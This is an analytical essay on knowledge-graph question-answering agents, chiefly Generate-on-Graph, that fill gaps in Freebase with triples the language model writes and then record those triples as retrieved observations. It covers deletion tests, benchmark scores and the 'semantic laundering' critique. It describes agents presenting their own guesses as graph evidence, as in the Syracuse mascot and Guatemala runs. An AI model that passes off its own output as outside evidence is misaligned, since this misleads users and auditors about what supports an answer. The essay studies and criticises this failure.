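# Language-model agents that treat facts they generated as evidence retrieved from a knowledge graph

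## Knowledge graphs, missing facts and agents that search

A knowledge graph stores facts, each of which links two things by a named relation. For example, (Apple Inc, headquarter, Cupertino) links a company to a town. Researchers have built agents that use these graphs to answer questions. A language model chooses what to look up, reads the results, and continues until it can answer. The answer then rests on stored facts that a reader can inspect, not only on what the model retained from training. But the graphs are incomplete, and some agents generate the missing facts themselves.

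*Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent asked for the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters. The agent looks up Apple in the graph and finds Cupertino. It then looks up Cupertino and finds that the town is in California and adjoins Palo Alto, but finds no time zone. The language model therefore generates the fact (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time), and the agent uses it to answer correctly. One step came from the graph and the other from the model, but a reader who sees both facts in the same notation cannot tell which is which. The time-zone fact can be true without any support from outside the model.

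### Triples, paths and gaps

Each fact in the graph is a triple (h, r, t), made of a head, a relation and a tail. The graph is a set of such triples, G = {(h, r, t)}, where h and t come from a stock of entities (people, towns, companies) and r from a stock of relations. A question names a starting point, the topic entity e₀, and its answer eₙ lies at the end of a chain of triples:

e₀ –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₙ→ eₙ

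The chain for the Apple question runs from Apple Inc to Cupertino to Pacific Standard Time, so n = 2. Questions with n greater than 1 are multi-hop, and researchers call the correct chain the gold path. Conventional tests of graph question answering guarantee that every triple on the gold path is in G. A graph is incomplete for a question when at least one triple (eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, eᵢ) on the gold path is missing from G. Even a graph with a billion triples is incomplete for the Apple question if it lacks the triple for Cupertino's time zone.

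Gaps like this are common. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a Google count in which Freebase, the collaboratively built graph behind most of the experiments on this subject, had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) explains that graphs inherit the omissions of the websites and textbooks they draw on, and that some sources are inaccessible or exist only on paper. Extraction software misses statements even in text it processes (the best systems recovered only 75% on one popular benchmark), and human editors run out of time, especially for obscure entries. The paper's running example is a graph entry for Marie Curie that lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French one, and her Nobel Prize in Physics but not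 the one in Chemistry. The paper defines recall as the share of all true triples matching a given pattern that are in the graph, so recall for Curie's citizenships is 1/3, though nothing in the entry indicates that any are missing.

For this reason, most large graphs come with the open-world assumption, under which the truth of an absent triple is unknown. The closed-world assumption treats an absent triple as false, which suits a company's list of its own employees. If a graph has no triple linking Curie to Australian citizenship, the closed-world answer to whether she was an Australian citizen is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". An agent that finds no time zone for Cupertino in an open-world graph has therefore learned nothing about Cupertino, and it is sensible to look for the fact elsewhere. The missing triple is also no evidence for whatever the model then writes to fill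 the gap.

### How an agent searches

These agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a method named for reasoning and acting. In each round of a loop, the language model writes a thought, a line or two of working notes, and then an action, a command to an outside tool. The tool's output goes into the running record as an observation, and the whole record becomes the model's input for the next round. In the original experiments the tool was Wikipedia, with three commands: search[entity] returned the first five sentences of a page, lookup[string] returned the next sentence containing a given string, and finish[answer] ended the run. Formally, the model picks its action aₜ given the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation. A thought lengthens the context but doesn't affect anything outside the model, so it produces no observation.

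The model thus writes the thoughts and actions in the record, while the observations come from outside sources. Yao and colleagues count this among the method's merits because a reader can readily tell the model's own knowledge from outside information. That claim is fair for their Wikipedia tool, but it holds only as long as every observation comes from an outside source.

They also labelled 200 runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from a model reasoning without any lookup. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookup and none of ReAct's. However, 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. One remedy they tried was to give up on the search after a fixed number of steps and take a majority vote over answers the model produced from memory. These answers replaced the whole search and were never added to it as observations. On HotpotQA,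 a set of multi-hop questions over Wikipedia, this remedy raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.4% to 35.1%.

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that searches a knowledge graph. It starts from the topic entities, say Canberra. A fixed query lists every relation attached to Canberra, and the language model keeps the most promising ones (capital of, country, territory). Further queries fetch the entities at the other end of those relations, Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and the model prunes these too. The model then judges whether the paths collected so far are enough to answer from. If not, the agent starts another round from the new entities. It keeps N = 3 paths at a time and runs for at most D = 3 rounds, which takes up to 2ND + D + 1 = 22 calls to the model. The agent is search-only in the sense that every triple on a path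 is retrieved, since the queries can return only what the graph stores.

When a triple is missing, the agent can't continue along that path, though it can sometimes take another route. Otherwise it reaches its depth limit, and by design the model then answers purely from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. This happens even when no facts have been deliberately removed. Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the agent's correct answers rested on the model's memory alone, and that around 7% needed both memory and explored paths. So a "search-only" agent takes its paths from the graph, but its answer may still come from memory. Sometimes the agent gives no answer. When Xu and colleagues deleted the triple placing the Appalachian Mountains in North America and asked where the mountains run, Think-on-Graph found no path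 and output a request for more information.

### True, grounded, textually supported, labelled

Most of the confusion about gap-filling agents comes from conflating four properties. A triple is true if it holds in the world. An answer is grounded if a source outside the model supports every step the answer needs. A triple has textual support if some passage states or entails it. A triple is labeled by origin if the record shows whether it came from the graph, a text or the model.

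An answer can be true without being grounded in the knowledge graph. Xu and colleagues' agent was asked which Canadian province was the location for the television show *The Lottery*. It retrieved the fact that the show was filmed in Montreal, but failed to select the relation that would have given Montreal's province. It then had the model write (Montreal, located_in, Quebec). Quebec is correct, and the graph contained that fact under the relation the agent had passed over, but the agent did not get its answer from there.

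An answer can also be grounded in the graph at every step and still be false. When asked for the spring training stadium of the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic, Think-on-Graph answered "Bright House Field" from a stored triple about the Philadelphia Phillies. The triple was out of date because the stadium had changed its name. An old match programme that used the old name would support the triple, but the triple would still be out of date.

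*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) centers on the difference between a triple that is correct and one that some passage entails. Freebase, for example, records Larry Baer's leadership of the San Francisco Giants through an unnamed node, m.011zsc4_, that links the person, the team and a start date. The triple (San Francisco Giants, organization.leadership, m.011zsc4_) correctly records part of that relationship, but no newspaper article would state it because the node exists only within Freebase.

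Labeling a fact's origin is a separate issue. The agent records the triple about Quebec in the same form as the retrieved triple about Montreal, so neither shows where it came from, although only one is grounded. When the same agent was asked for the mascot of Syracuse University's sports teams, its search found nothing and the model wrote "Orangemen", which is a name for the team (the mascot is Otto the Orange). Labeling that answer "written by the model" would not have corrected it, but it would have given the reader a reason to check it.

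### The deletion test

Researchers mostly study missing facts by removing them from an existing graph. The standard procedure, introduced by Xu and colleagues, uses two sets of questions over Freebase: WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), where most questions need one hop, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), where many need several. Each question comes with a formal query that yields the correct answer. Running the query on the full graph identifies the crucial triples, which are those on the gold path. The procedure drops each crucial triple with probability p, set at 20, 40, 60 or 80%. When it drops a triple, it also removes every other relation between the same two entities. To save computing costs, the team used random samples of 1,000 questions.

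At p = 40%, this removed an average of 4.3 edges per CWQ question and 13.9 per WebQSP question. Because each crucial triple is drawn for removal independently, some questions keep all of theirs. A question with two crucial triples keeps both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A score in the "40% incomplete" column therefore includes some questions with no crucial triples missing.

The usual measure is Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's top answer matches an accepted one:

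Hits@1 = (questions whose top answer is correct) / (all questions)

On CWQ, with GPT-3.5 as the language model, Think-on-Graph scored 47.2% on the complete graph, 37.9% with 40% of the crucial triples missing, and 31.4% with 80% missing. These scores are based only on the final answer.

Stronger models have not removed the problem. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, repeated the test with two 2026 models. On WebQSP, Think-on-Graph fell from 86.2% to 78.6% at the 40% setting with GPT-5.5, and from 85.8% to 78.6% with Claude Opus 4.8. With no graph at all, the same models scored 79.1% and 80.7%, so searching a damaged graph was slightly worse than not searching. On CWQ, however, GPT-5.5 scored about the same with the damaged graph as without a graph, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored more than five points higher with it.

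The test is convenient because the experimenter knows exactly which triples are missing and can check what an agent puts in their place, but it is not very realistic. El Khatib and Difallah concede that random deletion may miss the pattern of real gaps, which cluster in neglected classes and around obscure entities. Also, a model trained on the web may well remember a famous fact that was deleted from Freebase, such as where the Appalachians are, and this probably inflates the scores of agents that fill gaps from memory. The dataset IKGWQ, from *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (2025), tries to be more realistic by rebuilding WebQSP and CWQ questions around real updates to the facts, so that entities as well as triples can be missing, but it has only 200 questions.

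The effect of missing triples also depends on which ones are removed. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) held questions and answers fixed and removed edges according to four rules. Removing edges next to the answer hurt performance most, while removing context around the question's starting point often made no difference and occasionally helped. They point out that a single drop in score can mix lost evidence with a system's failure to use the evidence that remains, or with a scoring rule that rejects an acceptable answer because it is worded differently. A fall in Hits@1 therefore shows that missing triples hurt performance, but not much about how they do so.

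### Letting the model write the missing text

The obvious way past a stall is to have the language model supply the missing fact, an idea older than graph agents. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) had one model write a few sentences of background for another, BERT, which then filled in blanks in factual statements. BERT got 29.0% right with this background, 30.5% with none and 42.8% with a retrieved paragraph, even though its built-in classifier rated at least 95% of the written passages as fitting the question. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) tried the idea with the much larger InstructGPT and reached 71.6% on TriviaQA and 54.4% on WebQ, about four points above a leading system that retrieved real documents. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method resembles this earlier work,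 though it has the model write single triples rather than whole passages.

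## How an agent generates a missing triple and records it as an observation

Generate-on-Graph, the system that answered the question about Apple's time zone, set the pattern for agents that fill gaps. Xu and colleagues use the language model both as the agent that decides what to look up, as in Think-on-Graph, and as a second knowledge graph that the agent can consult when Freebase lacks the facts it needs. Later researchers have criticised the second role and some have replaced it, though they still use Generate-on-Graph as a baseline and mostly keep its deletion test. The method requires no training, only a loop and a handful of prompts. Xu and colleagues published the prompts with transcripts of several runs, so readers can follow a generated triple to the final answer.

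The agent runs a ReAct loop in which the model chooses from three actions. Search[entity] looks up an entity in Freebase, Generate[thought] has the model write new triples, and Finish[answer] ends the run. The prompt gives three worked examples of the format before the question.

### Searching the graph

A search starts with exploring, in which fixed queries in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, list every relation attached to the entity. For Apple Inc, these are founder, headquarter and CEO. In the filtering step, the model reads the list alongside its latest thought ("I need to find out where is the Apple's headquarters") and picks the relevant relations (three in the published prompt). The agent then records the triples under those relations as the observation. In the Apple example, the model keeps only the headquarter relation, so the observation is (Apple Inc, headquarter,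 Cupertino).

Every triple in such an observation comes from the graph, but the model selects which ones appear. It has many candidates to filter out, especially in the WebQSP test, where the median starting entity has about 427 neighbouring nodes, compared with about 27 in CWQ. In the run about *The Lottery*, the model passed over the relation for Montreal's province, which had the unhelpful name base.biblioness.bibs_location.state, and the observation listed museums, festivals and a bar instead.

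When filtering goes well, the agent can get through fairly awkward parts of Freebase by search alone. To find where the artist of the "Country Nation World Tour" went to college, the agent searches the tour and finds Brad Paisley, then searches Paisley and finds three unnamed nodes under the relation person.education. It searches all three, finds a high school and two universities, and answers Belmont University. On the same question, Think-on-Graph followed the entry for "Bachelor's degree" to an unrelated education record and wrongly answered the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The successful run contains no generated triples, so a reader can trace each step back to Freebase.

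### Generating a triple

The model calls Generate when it finds no direct answer in its observations, so it can call it even when the graph contains the answer. Using GPT-3.5 on CWQ, Xu and colleagues report a Generate rate of 21.0% with no triples removed, compared with 35.9% when 40% of the crucial triples are removed. They explain that the agent also generates when it has selected the wrong relation or when the answer is more than one hop away.

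Generate has three stages. First, the system uses BM25 to choose related triples from earlier observations. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rarer words more weight. When the missing fact is the time zone of Cupertino, the system chooses (Cupertino, located_in, California) and (Cupertino, adjoin, Palo Alto).

The model then receives these triples under the heading "Known Triples", together with its current thought, and writes new ones. According to the prompt, the new triples "may come from your inherent knowledge directly or reasoning from the given ...". The system repeats this step n times to reduce errors, using a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output vary between attempts. In the example Xu and colleagues give, one draft puts Cupertino on Pacific Standard Time, another puts both Cupertino and California on Pacific Standard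 Time, and a third puts Cupertino on Eastern Standard Time.

Finally, the model verifies the generated triples by reading them alongside the question and selecting some to become the observation. In the illustration, it selects only (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time).

Xu and colleagues describe this last stage as choosing the triples that are more likely to be accurate, but their printed prompt has the model select "relevant triples to the question" "based on your inherent knowledge". Relevance and accuracy differ even in the Apple example, where the model discarded a triple about California that was as true as the one it kept. The prompt also opens with "Given the existing triples", yet its template has slots only for the question and the generated triples, so it can't include retrieved facts that might contradict a draft. The check therefore adds no new observation, which is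 one of the few things that could strengthen a claim under the definitions in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026).

The difference between the two actions is easier to see in symbols. Write τᵢ for the thought in round i, e for the entity under search, R(e) for the relations attached to it, q for the question and Oᵢ for the observation. A search gives

Oᵢ = {(h, r, t) ∈ G : e is h or t, and r ∈ Filter(τᵢ, R(e))}

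and a Generate action gives

Kᵢ = BM25(τᵢ, O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oᵢ₋₁)

Dⱼ = Model(τᵢ, Kᵢ), for j = 1, …, n

Oᵢ = Verify(q, D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

Here Kᵢ is the set of related triples and Dⱼ is one draft. The graph G limits what a search can return, but it affects a Generate action only through any retrieved triples in Kᵢ. The result of either action is called Oᵢ.

If the model has written the name of an entity that is new to the agent, the system must also find the code that identifies the entity in Freebase. It uses BM25 to fetch entities with similar names, along with their types (city, person, sports team), and the model picks the best match by type. The agent can then search the new entity, and the triples it gets back will be real Freebase triples.

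### Finishing and rolling back

The prompt requires the model to answer with a complete entity label that appeared in the triples, or to output Finish[unknown] if it doesn't know the answer. After Finish[unknown], the system rolls back and searches one hop further out from the last entity it looked up.

This is a good rule because it makes the agent search the graph again when the model outputs "unknown". But a model that has just generated a plausible triple has an answer to give, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent doesn't search the next hop, even if the missing fact is there.

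The requirement that the answer appear in the triples also doesn't ensure that the triples support it. In one run, the question was when a team led by Larry Baer last won the World Series. The agent retrieved the date Baer began leading the San Francisco Giants, 2012-01-01, and gave it as its answer, but the accepted answer is the 2014 World Series. The date met the requirement because it appeared in the triples, all of which were retrieved, even though it was unrelated to a World Series win. The requirement is weaker still for generated triples, because the model can write a label into the record in one round and use it to meet the requirement in the next.

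### Where the origin of a triple drops out

A careful reader of the full transcript can tell where each triple came from. The line "Generate[the time zone of Cupertino]" stands directly above the triple about Pacific Standard Time, and the thought before it mentions the model's "inherent knowledge". Anyone who relies on the triples without the surrounding lines, including the model in later rounds, can miss this. Information about origin disappears or becomes misleading at six places in the published design.

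1. The verification prompt still describes the candidates as "LLM-generated triples". The ones that pass then enter the record under the word "Observation", in the same notation as stored triples, and without that description.

2. A triple that the model recalled and a triple that it inferred from retrieved facts look the same. The inferred one might have some outside support, if the inference is sound. The recalled one has none, and the output has no field for saying which is which.

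3. The drafts vanish. In the Apple illustration one draft in three gave the wrong time zone, which is just the sort of thing a reader would want to know about the surviving triple.

4. A later Generate action can draw on the output of an earlier one. BM25 picks related triples from previous observations, and Xu and colleagues make no exception for generated ones, which would come back to the model as "Known Triples". There is some doubt here, because the slot in the prompt is named "Explored Triples", and that could mean retrieved triples only. None of the published transcripts contains a second Generate action that would settle it.

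5. Entity linking gives a generated name a genuine Freebase code. The code shows that the entity exists in the graph, and it is no evidence for the relation that the model has just asserted. *GenSPARQL* (2026), which adds a generating operator to SPARQL, draws the same line for its own mapping step: every mapped entity belongs to the graph, but whether the generated value is correct depends on the language model.

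6. Finish returns a bare label. "Quebec" looks the same whether the last step was a search or a guess.

An origin field marking each triple as retrieved or generated would prevent most cases in which an agent treats its own output as evidence from the knowledge graph. The system already has this information when it writes the observation, because it has just run the action that produced the triple.

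### A correct answer about Guatemala

The published run on Guatemala shows how these steps work together when the agent reaches the correct answer. The question is "Which nation has the Alta Verapaz Department and is in Central America?" The experimenters had deleted the direct links for both halves of the question from the graph: four triples connecting Alta Verapaz with Guatemala and two connecting Guatemala with Central America.

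The agent first searches for Alta Verapaz Department. The observation lists several towns in the department, two population nodes, and its administrative type, "Guatemalan department". The model sensibly infers from this stored type that the country is Guatemala, and a reader can check the inference. The agent then searches for Guatemala, and the next observation gives its continent as North America and Spanish as a language spoken there.

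In its third thought, the model writes that the information puts Guatemala "in North America, not Central America", and treats this as a conflict. It suggests that this may be because Central America is a region and not strictly a continent. It then writes that it needs to "verify" the point and selects the action Generate[Central America includes Guatemala].

In the Apple and Montreal runs, the model filled the brackets with an open topic or question, such as which province Montreal is in. Here it fills them with the statement it is checking, which makes it more likely to generate triples that agree with that statement. The table lists the four triples it generates alongside the two retrieved triples that mattered, and adds a column for origin that the agent's record doesn't have.

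| Triple in the record | Origin |
|---|---|
| (Alta Verapaz Department, administrative_area.administrative_area_type, Guatemalan department) | Freebase |
| (Guatemala, countries.continent, North America) | Freebase |
| (Alta Verapaz Department, country.administrative_area_of, Guatemala) | Model |
| (Central America, region.includes, Guatemala) | Model |
| (Guatemala, country.geographic_region, Central America) | Model |
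| (North America, continent.includes, Central America) | Model |

Two of the generated triples state the same fact in opposite directions, which makes one claim look like two. The last triple in the table, that Central America is a region within North America, restates the model's own explanation from the previous thought as a fact. The model then writes, "Based on the new triples, I can confirm" that Guatemala is in Central America, and correctly answers Guatemala.

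The geography here is all true, but the model hasn't confirmed it in the ordinary sense, because it wrote the statement and then wrote the triples it cited in support. Xu and colleagues describe the result as a successful inference from the model's knowledge and the retrieved triple about North America. The retrieved triple can't contribute much, since Canada is in North America too, so only the model's memory distinguished Guatemala from a country outside the region.

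### A wrong answer about a mascot

In the shorter run on Syracuse University, the agent has to name the mascot of Syracuse University Athletics. The experimenters had deleted none of the triples needed to answer the question. The agent searches the athletics programme and gets back four triples, which link the programme to a headquarters, a parent organisation and two awards, all of them unnamed nodes.

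The model's next thought is that there is "no information about the mascot", so it needs to generate some. The observation contains no such information, but the graph does. The main prompt explains unnamed nodes and says the model can search them, which it did successfully for Brad Paisley. The parent node presumably led to the university. The agent searched none of the four nodes and ran Generate[What is the mascot of Syracuse University Athletics].

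The new observation is one triple, (Syracuse University Athletics, athletics_brand.mascot, Orangemen). The relation name looks like a plausible Freebase relation for mascots, with a type before the dot and a property after it. The related triples the model had were about offices and awards, so they couldn't have supported any particular mascot. In the next thought, the model writes that the mascot is Orangemen, without hedging or mentioning that it generated this fact one round earlier, and the run ends.

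The mistake is easy to make from memory because "Orangemen" is a name for the university's teams. It would also have been hard to catch through verification as described, because the same model would have checked the triple it generated, and its association between Syracuse and "Orangemen" would have been just as strong the second time.

The mascot triple looks as reliable as the triples about Guatemala. All of them have tidy relation names and appear under the same heading, and the model treats each as settled in its next thought. If anything, the Guatemala record looks more suspicious, because it contains an apparent conflict and an attempt to explain it away.

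### The case for letting the model write

The design is reasonable because language models can supply many facts that graphs lack. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 without a graph answered 55.6% of the CWQ questions and 75.7% of the WebQSP ones. If Freebase lacks the time zone of Cupertino, the model can generate it so that the agent doesn't stall. This works reasonably well as an answering strategy, and Generate-on-Graph outscored Think-on-Graph at every level of deletion.

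It also makes sense to generate triples during the search, with the retrieved ones in the prompt, rather than ask the model for an answer from scratch. Xu and colleagues varied the number of related triples they gave Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat before it generated new ones. Relevant triples helped significantly. They think this is because nearby facts prompt the model's memory and give it something to reason from. In most cases the benefit rose and then fell as they added more triples, and they attribute the fall to noise.

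The Appalachian question from the deletion test partly illustrates this help. After the triple that places the range in North America was deleted, a search returned several peaks in the range, including Bald Eagle Mountain, Spaulding Mountain and Old Rag Mountain. The model then generated the right continent. Xu and colleagues say that the agent could infer the location from what it knew about the three mountains. But the retrieved triples only connect the mountains to the range, and none in the published transcript mentions North America, so the location of the peaks also had to come from the model. The observation with the generated continent also gave the range two starting points under one relation, "Alabama" and "North America", and the model used the second. The retrieved triples therefore helped steer the model's recall, but they don't support what it recalled.

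Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to search a graph as an agent and its ability to supply facts as a knowledge graph are not entirely the same. Without a graph, Llama-3 scored higher than Qwen-1.5 on both sets of questions (54.0% against 47.0% on CWQ), but with the complete graph, Qwen-1.5 scored higher on both (63.3% against 59.6%). Recording the two contributions separately would at least help show which one needs improving.

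Xu and colleagues acknowledge the main risk as a limitation. The model may hallucinate, that is, state something invented as fact, during the Generate action. They call this "unavoidable for existing LLMs" and use repeated drafts and a verification step to reduce it. They also concede that the method does worse than simply prompting the model to reason step by step when the graph is very incomplete. They don't discuss labelling generated triples, which would preserve the strengths of their design. The model could recall Cupertino's time zone just as well if the record then marked the triple as recalled.

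### What later systems changed

Most later criticism concerns the source of the new fact. El Khatib and Difallah object that a model asked for missing knowledge may introduce "hallucinated evidence", so they have it choose from candidates predicted from the graph's structure instead. Kang and colleagues take candidates from retrieved text, add no triple if the text doesn't support one, and store the source passages with each triple they accept.

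Kang and colleagues also write that Generate-on-Graph admits every candidate it generates, and in one of their tests they count 507 admitted triples and no rejections. This seems to contradict the verification step, but most likely they count only the triples that step outputs. The verifier chooses among drafts, so it can discard Eastern Standard Time in favour of Pacific, but the method has no rule for rejecting a triple that lacks support outside the model.

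Giving an agent outside sources does not always stop it from recording generated facts as retrieved ones. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* argues that relying only on the model's memory fails for facts outside its training data, so it pairs an agent that searches the graph with one that searches Wikipedia. A judge, also a language model, merges their answers to each sub-question. But if the graph agent runs out of steps or can't match an entity to the graph, the model reasons out an answer from its own knowledge, and the system records it as the graph agent's answer. The Wikipedia agent has the same fallback. The judge sees each agent's chain of reasoning, which may reveal the fallback, but the running memory keeps only the sub-question, the two agents' answers and the judge's decision. The model later composes the final answer from this memory, where two answers from its own knowledge can appear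 to be agreement between the graph and Wikipedia.

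## Whether passing through a tool can turn a guess into evidence

When the agent generated a mascot for Syracuse University's teams, its guess entered the record as an observation. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, an essay from January 2026, Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar argue that the same thing can happen in any agent that treats whatever a tool returns as an observation. They write that such systems confuse how a statement arrived with why anyone should believe it. The essay offers definitions, a theorem and some illustrative code, but no experiments.

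### Warrant, and what can add to it

The essay's central term is warrant, meaning the chain of justification that links a proposition P to observations:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

Here O is the set of observations that ground P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from them to P. One state of warrant is stronger than another if it includes more observations or a stronger set of rules. A step is epistemically relevant only if it increases warrant, which it can do by adding a new observation or a new validated rule. A rule is validated if someone has established its correctness from outside, as with a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Text sampled from a language model doesn't qualify. A tool call changes the state of the system by adding a line to the record, but by default it doesn't increase warrant.

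Semantic laundering happens when a weakly warranted proposition P₁ enters a boundary B (a tool call, an interface, another model) and a strongly warranted P₂ = B(P₁) comes out, with no epistemically relevant step in between. The definition makes sense if "strong" refers to the status that the system gives P₂, which can rise without any added support. Romanchuk and Bondar describe it this way elsewhere in the essay. "Strong" can't be taken literally if warrant just is the chain ⟨O, I⟩, because nothing has joined the chain and so P₂ has no more warrant than P₁ had.

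The Generate action fits this description well. It adds no observation from outside and applies no validated rule, yet its output becomes an observation.

Laundering is easy to confuse with other failures, and the runs from Generate-on-Graph help to separate them.

| Answer | Correct? | Supported by what the agent retrieved? | Did the agent record a generated triple as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
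| Quebec, as the province where *The Lottery* was filmed | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Orangemen", as the Syracuse mascot | No | No | Yes |
| 2012-01-01, as the date of the Giants' last World Series win under Larry Baer | No | No | No |
| A correct answer from GPT-4 with no graph | Yes | No | No |

A claim is hallucinated if its content is false and laundered if it is given unearned status. The mascot is both, the date is only hallucinated, and Quebec is only laundered. GPT-4's unaided answer lacks support but isn't laundered, because nobody has presented it as a finding from a graph. Prompt injection requires an attacker to plant text (in a web page, say) that diverts the agent from its task, but laundering can result from the ordinary design of the system.

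Romanchuk and Bondar also call laundering an architectural version of the Gettier problem, the puzzle of beliefs that are justified and true but aren't knowledge, because their justification has nothing to do with what makes them true. An example is someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. The comparison fits the Quebec example better than the Orangemen one, since a Gettier case requires a true belief. Even there the fit is loose, because the model probably wrote "Quebec" because many texts place Montreal there, so it wasn't right by luck in the way the clock reader is.

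### Observers, computations and generators

To keep a guess from becoming evidence by passing through a tool, the essay sorts tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, return the state of something external. Computations, such as sorting, deterministically transform observations the system already has. Generators, such as language models, produce new propositions. Only the results of observers and computations may count as observations.

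Sorting Generate-on-Graph's two actions this way takes some care, because each is a chain of steps.

| Step | Class | Effect on the triples |
|---|---|---|
| Search: the fixed query | Observer | Reads stored triples |
| Search: filtering by the model | None fits | Leaves some stored triples out |
| Generate: BM25 selection | Computation | Ranks triples already in the record |
| Generate: drafting | Generator | Writes new triples |
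| Generate: verification | Generator | Keeps some drafts and drops others |

The filter in Search is a problem for the classification. A language model does the choosing and may choose differently next time, so the filter isn't a computation, but it writes no triples, so it isn't quite a generator either. A critic could object that search results have therefore passed through a model too, and that Search and Generate are less distinct than the essay suggests.

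The objection is right about what the agent concludes when it finds nothing. When the model wrote that there was "no information about the mascot", it was describing a filtered, one-hop view of Freebase, so the statement's reliability depended on the filter and the depth of the search. But the objection doesn't apply to the triples that the filter returns. Freebase stores (The Lottery, filming_locations, Montreal) word for word, and a reader can repeat the query and find it. A filter can mislead by omitting triples, while a generator can also add a false relation to the record. This suggests classifying individual triples rather than whole tools.

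Including database queries in the observer class also slightly overstates what they show. The essay describes a database query as returning the actual state of the external world, but a query to Freebase returns what people and software once entered there. One such query returned the outdated name of the Phillies' spring training stadium. Strictly, a query shows what the database contains, and the stored triple is a report about the world.

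### The self-licensing theorem

The essay's main result says that circular justification is inevitable in a system that meets three assumptions:

- The agent's statements and the tools' outputs belong to one type of proposition, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
- The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- A function A gives each proposition a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and text from a language model may influence that status.

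The proof takes six short steps.

1. The agent's model writes a proposition p₁.
2. A tool passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂.
3. The system accepts p₂ as an observation, because it accepts every tool result as one.
4. The system uses p₂ as an input to A(p₁), the decision about the status of p₁.
5. Since p₂ is the same type of proposition as p₁, one proposition of that type now helps to settle the standing of another.
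6. The status of p₁ therefore depends on the same kind of process that produced p₁, which is circular.

Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the theorem is a deduction from premises and write that it can't be validated statistically. It can't be used to estimate how often agents treat their own guesses as evidence, or how often those guesses are wrong.

"Inevitable" is also stronger than the proof supports. The third assumption is only that model text *may* influence a proposition's status, but the fourth step takes for granted that it does. An agent that answers by search alone never reaches the second step. The proof shows that nothing in such a system prevents the circle, which is still a serious defect if someone has to audit the system.

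There is a further gap between the last two steps, because two propositions can be of the same type without one being circular support for the other. If a second witness confirms the first, both have given testimony, but the second still adds support if neither got the story from the other. Circularity depends on a shared source. The essay covers this by treating the second model as epistemically equivalent to the first. That is hard to dispute in Generate-on-Graph, because one model does both the drafting and the checking. With two different models, researchers can measure how much their errors overlap.

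Most of Generate-on-Graph's published runs show laundering without the full circle. For example, when the agent requests the time zone of Cupertino, it has not yet asserted an answer, so there is no p₁ for the generated triple to confirm. The Guatemala run, in which the model wrote the statement to be verified inside the brackets, matches all six steps. The agent has only a crude version of the function A, because it can finish with an answer or with "unknown" but cannot report that an answer is probable and comes only from memory.

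### Recall as unattributed testimony

One objection to the essay is that a language model's recall has some value as evidence. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, and it was right half the time. Blind guessing would almost never produce an exact score. The model's answers carried information from people who watched the games, which reached the model's weights through published reports.

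A generated triple is similar to testimony from someone who no longer remembers where they heard it. Such testimony can be good evidence, but nobody can trace it to its source. Because models can't reliably identify the origin of what they state, Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, compare each triple with passages from outside documents and don't use the model's factual memory at all.

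Romanchuk and Bondar would probably reply that the objection rests on confusing the quality of a source with a chain of justification. They hold that a proposition's standing depends only on its links to observations and admissible rules, not on any property of the component that produced it. Their imagined audit shows why they care about this. The system's operator is asked which observations grounded a tool's output and can answer only "Patterns in model weights", so the inquiry ends there. With a stored triple, the inquiry can at least continue to the database and perhaps to whoever made the entry.

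This is a good reply for anyone who needs an audit trail, but it is less convincing as a general account of evidence. People reasonably rely on instruments and experts whose inner workings they can't inspect, provided that someone has checked the track record. More importantly, on both views a recalled fact is no better supported after the model writes it into an observation than it was before. The evidence for it lies in the training text and the track record.

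### Whether "always weak" is too strong

The essay's sample code labels a confirmed result from an observer "strong" and anything from a generator "weak", with the comment "always weak, regardless of channel". On this view, a better model makes no difference, because even an ideal language model produces propositions and not observations.

This goes too far as a general principle, and the essay's own definitions allow a milder claim. Its erosion principle is only that interpretation and generation don't *automatically* preserve warrant, with an exception for systems that have explicit guarantees. A measured error rate might provide such a guarantee. Suppose someone tests a model on 1,000 capitals and finds it right 990 times. "When this model names a capital, it is right about 99% of the time" is then a rule established by someone outside the model, even though each answer is a sample from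 the model. Romanchuk and Bondar might answer that their examples of validated rules are derivations, verified algorithms and axioms, and that a success rate is none of these. But they count sensors as observers, and a thermometer also has an error rate.

In practice, it is hard to know which error rate applies. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 each exceeded 90% accuracy on stock-market data, were less accurate on older basketball games, and were never reliable on winning lottery numbers from any year. An error rate measured on one kind of fact is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. This is a particular problem for missing triples, because real gaps in a graph cluster around obscure entities, which the model has probably also read least about. An error rate measured on famous facts would understate how often the model is wrong about them.

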